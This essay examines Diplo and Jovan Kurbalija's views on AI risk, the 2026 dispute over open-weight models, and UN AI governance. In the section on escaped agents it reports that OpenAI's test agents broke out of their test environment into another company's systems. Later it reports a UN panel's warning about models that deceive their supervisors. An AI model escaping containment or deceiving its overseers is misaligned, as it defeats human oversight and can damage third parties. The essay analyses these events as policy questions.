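Many people on the other side of the debate don't think we have to choose between present and future harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, suggests caring about both, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways existing AI could make older dangers worse. For example, a program that misleads voters during an election by flooding social media with fake videos could also mislead a government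 during a standoff between nuclear powers.

Haste is another shared cause. A company that rushes testing may release a hiring tool that discriminates this year and an agent that nobody can stop a few years later. A law requiring independent tests before release would help with both. Kurbalija accepts that the classes of risk interact. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, which presented the experiments, quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate should not be "either-or", which fits the call to address all the classes. This reply works for haste and secrecy but doesn't remove every conflict. It works less well for a problem like biased training data, where the remedies differ.

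### Who gains from the warnings

The concentration claim is about motives and power. In Kyoto, Kurbalija found it paradoxical that the heads of a few big companies were touring parliaments to warn about the dangers of something they had created. He advised them to "stop investing in it if it is too dangerous".

He mentioned the usual defence, competition, but did not discuss it further. The argument is that a lab that stops alone hands the lead to rivals who may be less careful. This argument is coherent, but it could excuse almost anything, so a better test of sincerity is whether people at the labs would accept limits that bind their rivals too. Many say they would. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories of a letter of 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately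 pace" frontier AI. Signing such a letter is easier than slowing down, but people who were using fear only to get ahead would be unlikely to sign it.

The warnings also come from people who don't sell AI. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction to be treated as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026). The signatories included the heads of the top American labs, but also many academics, as well as politicians and people from civil society. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to give such warnings, left Google so he could criticise the technology freely.

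A self-interested warning can still be true, so the speaker's motive is a reason to check whether the danger is real. Swoboda and colleagues also note that industries usually play down their own harms, as tobacco and energy companies did. AI companies that exaggerate the harm they do risk provoking the regulation they would like to avoid.

Diplo returned to the question of motives in July 2026, after Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter in favour of open-weight models. *The great AI schism between closed and open weight models* divides the industry into an open camp and a closed camp, and describes the closed camp's outlook as rooted in security and existential risk. Diplo put Anthropic and OpenAI in the closed camp and called these positions "hardly coincidental". The two companies depend on selling access to closed models, while most of the letter's supporters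 make their money in other ways.

OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, but both signed the letter over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). This weakens the explanation that revenue decided who signed, because both companies would then have stayed off the letter, as Anthropic did. Their signatures don't show indifference to profit either, since signing doesn't require a company to publish any weights.

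Supporters of open models also have commercial interests. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells the chips that open models run on. Amazon and Microsoft, which also signed, rent out computers. If the model is free, customers have more left to spend on hardware and hosting. Kurbalija had made a similar point in Kyoto, when he said that Meta had competitive reasons for releasing its Llama models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest "from all sides" has taken over the debate and hidden its real difficulties.

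### The open letter and Amodei's answer

The economic half of Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is close to Diplo's case. The signatories argue that universities, public institutions and small companies can build on an open model without training one, that competition lowers prices, and that customers keep control of their data. Diplo adds a benefit that the signatories don't claim, transparent handling of the knowledge that went into a model, which would require public training data as well as public weights.

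On security, the signatories admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone depends on two or three of them, one failure affects everyone. Brookings adds that safeguards in closed models can hinder defenders, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks may also refuse to help find and fix a weakness.

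Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban, and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, and he says this danger is the same whether or not the weights are open.

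Open weights are relevant to his second fear, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It is hard to apply safeguards to an open-weight model or to monitor its use. Above all, the developer cannot withdraw the weights after releasing them.

The signatories also accept that last fact. The dispute is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ between fields. Programmers can often release a fix within days of finding a software flaw. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years. The letter draws on the history of open-source software, so its argument is most convincing for cybersecurity and least convincing for biology. Amodei wants tests to settle the matter, with mandatory checks on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less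 capable models would be exempt, presumably including the small ones Diplo recommends.

Amodei also wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China and to prevent large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both measures would slow the Chinese labs whose open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. They are the best support for the concentration claim in the exchange, but they don't fit the claim well as Diplo states it, because Amodei justifies them mainly by the threat of authoritarian power and hardly mentions extinction.

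### What Moonshot removed

Governments were already testing open-weight models in the way Amodei proposed. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a British and an American government body jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were released. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once somebody directed it and gave it network access.

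Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in October, as a precaution, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor.

Supporters of open weights can cite Moonshot's removal of hacking material as evidence that a developer can reduce the danger before release, without a ban, and Moonshot accepted a less capable model to do so. The test results support Amodei's position at least as strongly. The score still rose by 48 points from one version to the next. Without the removal it would have risen by 57.5, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. The rest probably came from general programming skill, which a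 developer can't remove without ruining the product. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on hacking material again, and Moonshot has no way to stop them.

The model's size limits this somewhat. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class. A model that size is far too large to run on a criminal's laptop, but a state or a gang that rents computers could run it.

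### The escaped agents

In its July post, Diplo blamed fear for the slow progress of open models in the United States, and said "speculative reports" of an AI model escaping from a closed lab had recently added to that fear. But on 21 July, three days before the open letter, OpenAI had confirmed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into another company's computers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents ran on closed models, so Diplo could have used the case to support its own position.

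That autumn, a guest post on Diplo's blog did treat such incidents as fact. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) is mainly about who gained authority afterwards. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. It recommends outside audits, but the auditors would report to each company's board, and no public authority would receive the reports or could impose penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body. Görgen objects that authority went to the labs that had failed to contain their agents, while governments of the Global South had no part in the decisions.

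These are Görgen's views and not necessarily Diplo's, but they give the concentration claim a stronger basis. The July post treats fear of AI as suspect because it benefits the closed labs. Görgen thinks the danger is real, so the labs should not police themselves. Each new incident weakens the July post's argument and strengthens Görgen's. But the White House meeting doesn't show that closed labs in particular benefited, because the heads of Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft also attended.

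Görgen also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The managers answered that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Such haste can cause both present and future harms.

The incidents also conflict with Kurbalija's timetable. He classed AI escaping human control as a long-term risk, which would come after the monopolies he expected between about 2028 and 2033. The agents of 2026 caused no existential harm, and the damage they did could be repaired, but a small loss of control still happened years earlier than his timetable implied. A government that had taken "long-term" to mean it could wait would have had no plan for it.

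## How these views appear in Diplo's commentary on the United Nations

Since 2023 the United Nations has produced two expert reports on AI and a digital agreement, and has set up two AI bodies. These deal with both of Kurbalija's subjects, the power of a few companies and the possibility of losing control of AI. His comments on this UN work are mostly about whether small states can take part, and he made many of them while answering questions in webinars. Much of Diplo's other coverage is unsigned news, which doesn't show what he or his colleagues think.

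### The Advisory Body's reports

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, to recommend how the world should govern the technology. The group published an interim report that December, the month after the Bletchley summit.

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) has one sentence on loss of control, which notes a concern that "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" might threaten humanity's existence and adds that people disagree about how to assess such threats. The Advisory Body gave far more space to concentration, writing that a few companies in even fewer states develop AI and collect its rewards. Its list of risks includes "power concentration" and "technological dependency" but not AI escaping human control. It also wanted countries to be able to train local models on local data, and compared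 shared collections of adaptable models to generic medicines.

This is close to the balance that Kurbalija had found missing at Bletchley, but Diplo doesn't appear to have published a signed comment on the report. An unsigned Digital Watch notice, *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body launched its Interim Report*, uses the phrase "a significant step forward", which is too routine to count as a position. Digital Watch's first newsletter of 2024, *DW Weekly #141*, doesn't mention the report.

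Kurbalija gave his forecast for 2024 a few weeks after the UN report came out. According to the AI-generated summary in Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024), he credited European rules with balancing the risks of extinction, immediate harms and the monopolisation of knowledge. The summary doesn't mention the UN report, though Diplo's software has left out important remarks before. It includes a broader version of the distraction claim, in which AI as a whole takes attention from other subjects. Developing countries also need infrastructure, data protection and cybersecurity, and their diplomats have limited time. This version is easier to believe, but it counts against discussing AI monopolies as much as against discussing extinction.

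The experts were firmer about both dangers in the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). They wrote that nobody understands AI well enough to fully control its outputs, and that its development "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale". In a passage that the Social Science Research Council quotes, they recalled meeting people who feared "even extinction". They also found that seven rich countries belonged to all seven of the prominent AI governance initiatives they examined outside the UN, while 118 countries belonged to none. Many of the states Diplo works for are among those 118.

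The UN AI Advisory Body found that developing countries host none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters that can train large models. Its experts thought it unrealistic to promise these countries equal computing power, so they proposed shared resources, including open models. Kurbalija reaches a similar conclusion more bluntly, though he takes the lack of hardware less seriously. In the January 2026 webinar recorded by Digital Watch (2026), he said that when people at UN events complain of having no large language model, he answers "who cares?" He thinks a late start could even be a blessing if it leads countries to invest in the right things. Diplo does not seem to have published a signed comment on the final report either.

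### The Global Digital Compact

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month. Davies (2024) reports that they did so without a vote and that the compact commits them to discussing how to govern AI and technology companies' responsibilities. They also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, two of the Advisory Body's recommendations.

The Compact kept less of what the experts had written about concentration. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, finds the concern largely absent. Alison Gillwald, who heads the think tank Research ICT Africa, describes "a significant erosion" of equity principles and of commitments to international funding outside AI in the final version. She adds in the think tank's *Harnessing global cooperation* that reaching any agreement was perhaps a triumph,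 given the tensions between states.

Kurbalija was more enthusiastic. According to Digital Watch's transcript of his January 2025 forecast, he said the Compact had brought "new adrenaline" to a sleepy field and that Guterres had been right to act. His main worry was duplication. The UN already had a process for following up the World Summit on the Information Society, and he wanted to merge the two because small states struggle to follow parallel talks. He also compared modern agreements with Magna Carta and the Code of Hammurabi, and complained that the modern ones are too long.

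Kurbalija did not criticise how little the Compact contains about concentration, although earlier in the same webinar he had named the monopolisation of knowledge as one of three main AI risks. His own argument would lead a reader to expect him to raise McNeil's objection.

When a participant asked for Diplo's view, Kurbalija answered that "there is no Diplo view", because an organisation cannot be both "preacher and teacher", and said he was speaking for himself. This is a sensible rule for people who train diplomats from rival states, but Diplo doesn't always follow it. Later in the webinar, he invited the audience to ask Diplo's chatbot "what is the position and what we insist on". Diplo also took a view in its July 2026 post on open and closed models, an issue that divides governments as well as companies.

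### The Security Council and the regulation of uses

When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, speakers with very different aims warned about the concentration of power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio listed it alongside cyberattacks and misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Delegates from Guyana, Somalia, Sierra Leone and other states wanted international rules to stop a few countries or companies from dominating. The United States and others warned that too much regulation could itself centralise power.

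These details come from Digital Watch's *UN urges global rules to ensure AI benefits humanity*, an unsigned summary that states no Diplo position. Its opening line refers to "existential risks if weaponised", so evidently not everyone who writes for the observatory avoids such language, despite Kurbalija's dislike of it.

At the debate, Guterres called for legally binding limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. Kurbalija had taken a different approach to military AI that January, arguing in the Digital Watch transcript that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the algorithms largely alone. He said the Hague and Geneva Conventions already make a government responsible if its army uses AI drones unlawfully. He conceded that this is easier to say than to enforce, and that his doubts about "checking algorithms" were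 controversial.

Kurbalija's approach works best when somebody has chosen to use a system for a purpose. It works less well for accidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. Under his principle, OpenAI would be held responsible for the damage, but nobody outside the company would have had to check its precautions beforehand.

### The scientific panel and the Geneva Dialogue

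The two bodies that governments had promised in the Compact began work in 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July and presented it the following week at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society in Geneva.

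The panel's members warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN meetings. The Stack (2026) adds that they worried about models that deceive the people supervising them, and about agents that work too fast for a person to check. They asked for independent safety tests like those for medicines and aircraft, since safety otherwise "largely depends on developer goodwill". This conflicts with Kurbalija's preference for regulating uses. In a passage quoted in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), the members give a strong reason for wanting checks in advance, which is that by the time policymakers have evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act.

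The panel is much closer to Kurbalija on concentration and local capacity. According to the report, which McNeil quotes, "a handful of firms in a handful of countries" hold the computing power, data and talent. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services "may gain access to AI while losing practical control" over how well they fit its needs. Kurbalija has made the same argument about dependence since Kyoto.

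Diplo does not appear to have published a signed assessment of the Dialogue. CADE (2026), a civil society project that Diplo coordinates, summarises the panel's report neutrally. Before the meeting, Digital Watch's unsigned article *Why Geneva's AI week matters more than a single summit* welcomed the chance to discuss AI governance and digital development together. Kurbalija may agree, since he had wanted to merge UN processes, but the article isn't evidence of his opinion.

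In January 2026, though, he had predicted that the year would bring many meetings on AI governance and no real progress. He judged progress by whether a citizen, company or community with a digital problem could get help. By that standard he was right about the Dialogue, because it gave nobody a new place to complain. The UN has little power to enforce rules, and the next session is not until May 2027.

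But a year earlier he had quoted a diplomat from a small country who felt lost at large conferences. In Riyadh the diplomat was one of 4,000 people, and at the UN the diplomat represented one of 193 states. The Dialogue also drew about 4,000 delegates, but Guterres said that "every country has a seat at the table". This is the kind of progress Kurbalija had asked for, though it has not yet changed any company's behaviour.

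UN leaders may use the 2027 session to start discussing an AI treaty, according to The Stack. Kurbalija is wary of that. When students ask him for such a treaty, he tells them to draft one on a single page, article by article, to see whether it is possible. He would rather start from a particular harm, such as hate speech, and check whether existing law covers it.

### Whether the two dangers compete

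The panel under Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction from AI, covered both catastrophic risk and corporate power. This is some evidence that attention to the first does not push out attention to the second, since his panel would be a likely place to see that happen. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Guterres took three main points from the panel's report: the speed of AI development, the concentration of AI power, and AI's ability to deceive. Bengio told the Dialogue that "intelligence gives power" and warned against decisions that are reckless or that benefit only a minority. On this view, both dangers grow with AI's capability, because a more capable system can do more damage and gives more power to whoever controls it.

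The panel's example weakens Kurbalija's complaint but doesn't disprove it. The panel's reports are meant to inform governments without prescribing policy, so its members never had to decide which danger to tackle first.

Kurbalija's own evidence fits his argument less well. In the January 2025 webinar, he showed a chart of attention to three kinds of risk, which Diplo had based on policy documents and an AI analysis of media coverage. Extinction dominated in May 2023, but attention to it began to shrink in January 2024. By the end of that year, most attention was going to present risks, such as those to jobs and education, and monopolisation of knowledge was still getting much less. If fear of extinction had been drawing attention away from monopolisation, attention to monopolisation should have grown when that fear subsided. He gave no figures, so the test is rough, but it suggests that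 present harms can also draw attention away from corporate power.

McNeil better explains why the UN does so little about concentration. UN officials notice the problem, but they also want AI to spread quickly, especially in poorer countries, and rely on private investment to pay for it. A country may build its own data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models. The panel's proposed Global AI Fund could create the same dependence if big technology companies supply the computing power and training. McNeil objects that the panel recommends nothing that would directly redistribute control.

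McNeil accepts that the UN cannot force redistribution on anyone. But the UN has some choice over what it pays for. A fund that put open-weight models on public servers would still buy foreign chips, but no AI company could cut off the models. Bottom-up AI could therefore be useful to the UN as a condition on its spending.

### The *Global Times* interview

Kurbalija has also praised a Chinese approach to digital governance. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, interviewed him ten years after China introduced the idea of a "community of shared future in cyberspace". According to Digital Watch's *Open-source tech shapes the future of global AI governance*, he said the idea had never been more relevant. He placed open-source AI in a tradition of openness that began with the early internet protocols, and called the effect of models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies a "historic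 development". He also thought China's Global Governance Initiative could begin a new phase of international cooperation.

The connection with openness is only half convincing. Chinese labs let anyone download powerful models, but China's idea also stresses each state's sovereignty over the internet within its borders, and the Chinese government uses that authority to block foreign sites and censor domestic ones. This is missing from the summary, though Kurbalija may have raised it, since the newspaper and Digital Watch both chose what to include. He also defends the right of European governments to set rules for online content, so his sympathy for state authority isn't limited to China.

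Because Diplo advises diplomats from all states, the slogan is a bigger problem for it than the praise for DeepSeek. Diplomats pay close attention to whose phrases a person adopts, and this one belongs to one government. The summary introduces Kurbalija as Diplo's executive director and appears on the observatory he runs. Even if he says he speaks only for himself, a ministry wary of China could reasonably wonder whether Diplo's advice on AI is neutral.

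Diplo's advice to use open models has geopolitical consequences. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that AI capabilities are mainly in the United States and China. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, a ministry that follows this advice will often consider one. Diplo can still recommend open models to everyone, provided it is equally frank about the risks of depending on either country.

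### Similar words and actual influence

Kurbalija's views clearly shape his own webinars, and some of the language in UN texts resembles his. The UN AI Advisory Body's final report proposed a network of training centres to promote AI development that is "bottom-up, cross-domain, open and collaborative". Kurbalija and Teleanu had held their session on bottom-up AI at a UN forum eleven months earlier. But "bottom-up" is a common term in development work, and the Advisory Body used it differently. Its network would supply expertise, computing power and training data, whereas Diplo's main concern is that communities keep control of their knowledge.

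A month after Kurbalija's post on known and unknown risks, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote of "known, unknown, and as yet unknowable harms" and, like him, cited the precautionary principle. Both ideas were familiar long before either text, so the experts could have taken them from other sources.

Diplo tried to contribute to the Compact. In March 2024 it published three drafts of its own, which Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) describes. DiploAI wrote two of them, drawing on Diplo's material on digital governance. Teleanu also published a detailed analysis of the UN's first draft. There is no evidence that negotiators used any of this work. Diplo may have more influence through the thousands of officials it has trained, but that would be very hard to trace in a UN text.

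The most direct route was Kurbalija's post with the UN panel on digital cooperation in 2018 and 2019, since he describes that panel and the Compact as parts of one "sprint". While there, he proposed that the Internet Governance Forum run a help desk for governments. An official who needed a law on child safety, for example, could have called one place and reached experts from several fields. He says others diluted the proposal into "bureaucratic help desks", and he thinks that is why it failed.
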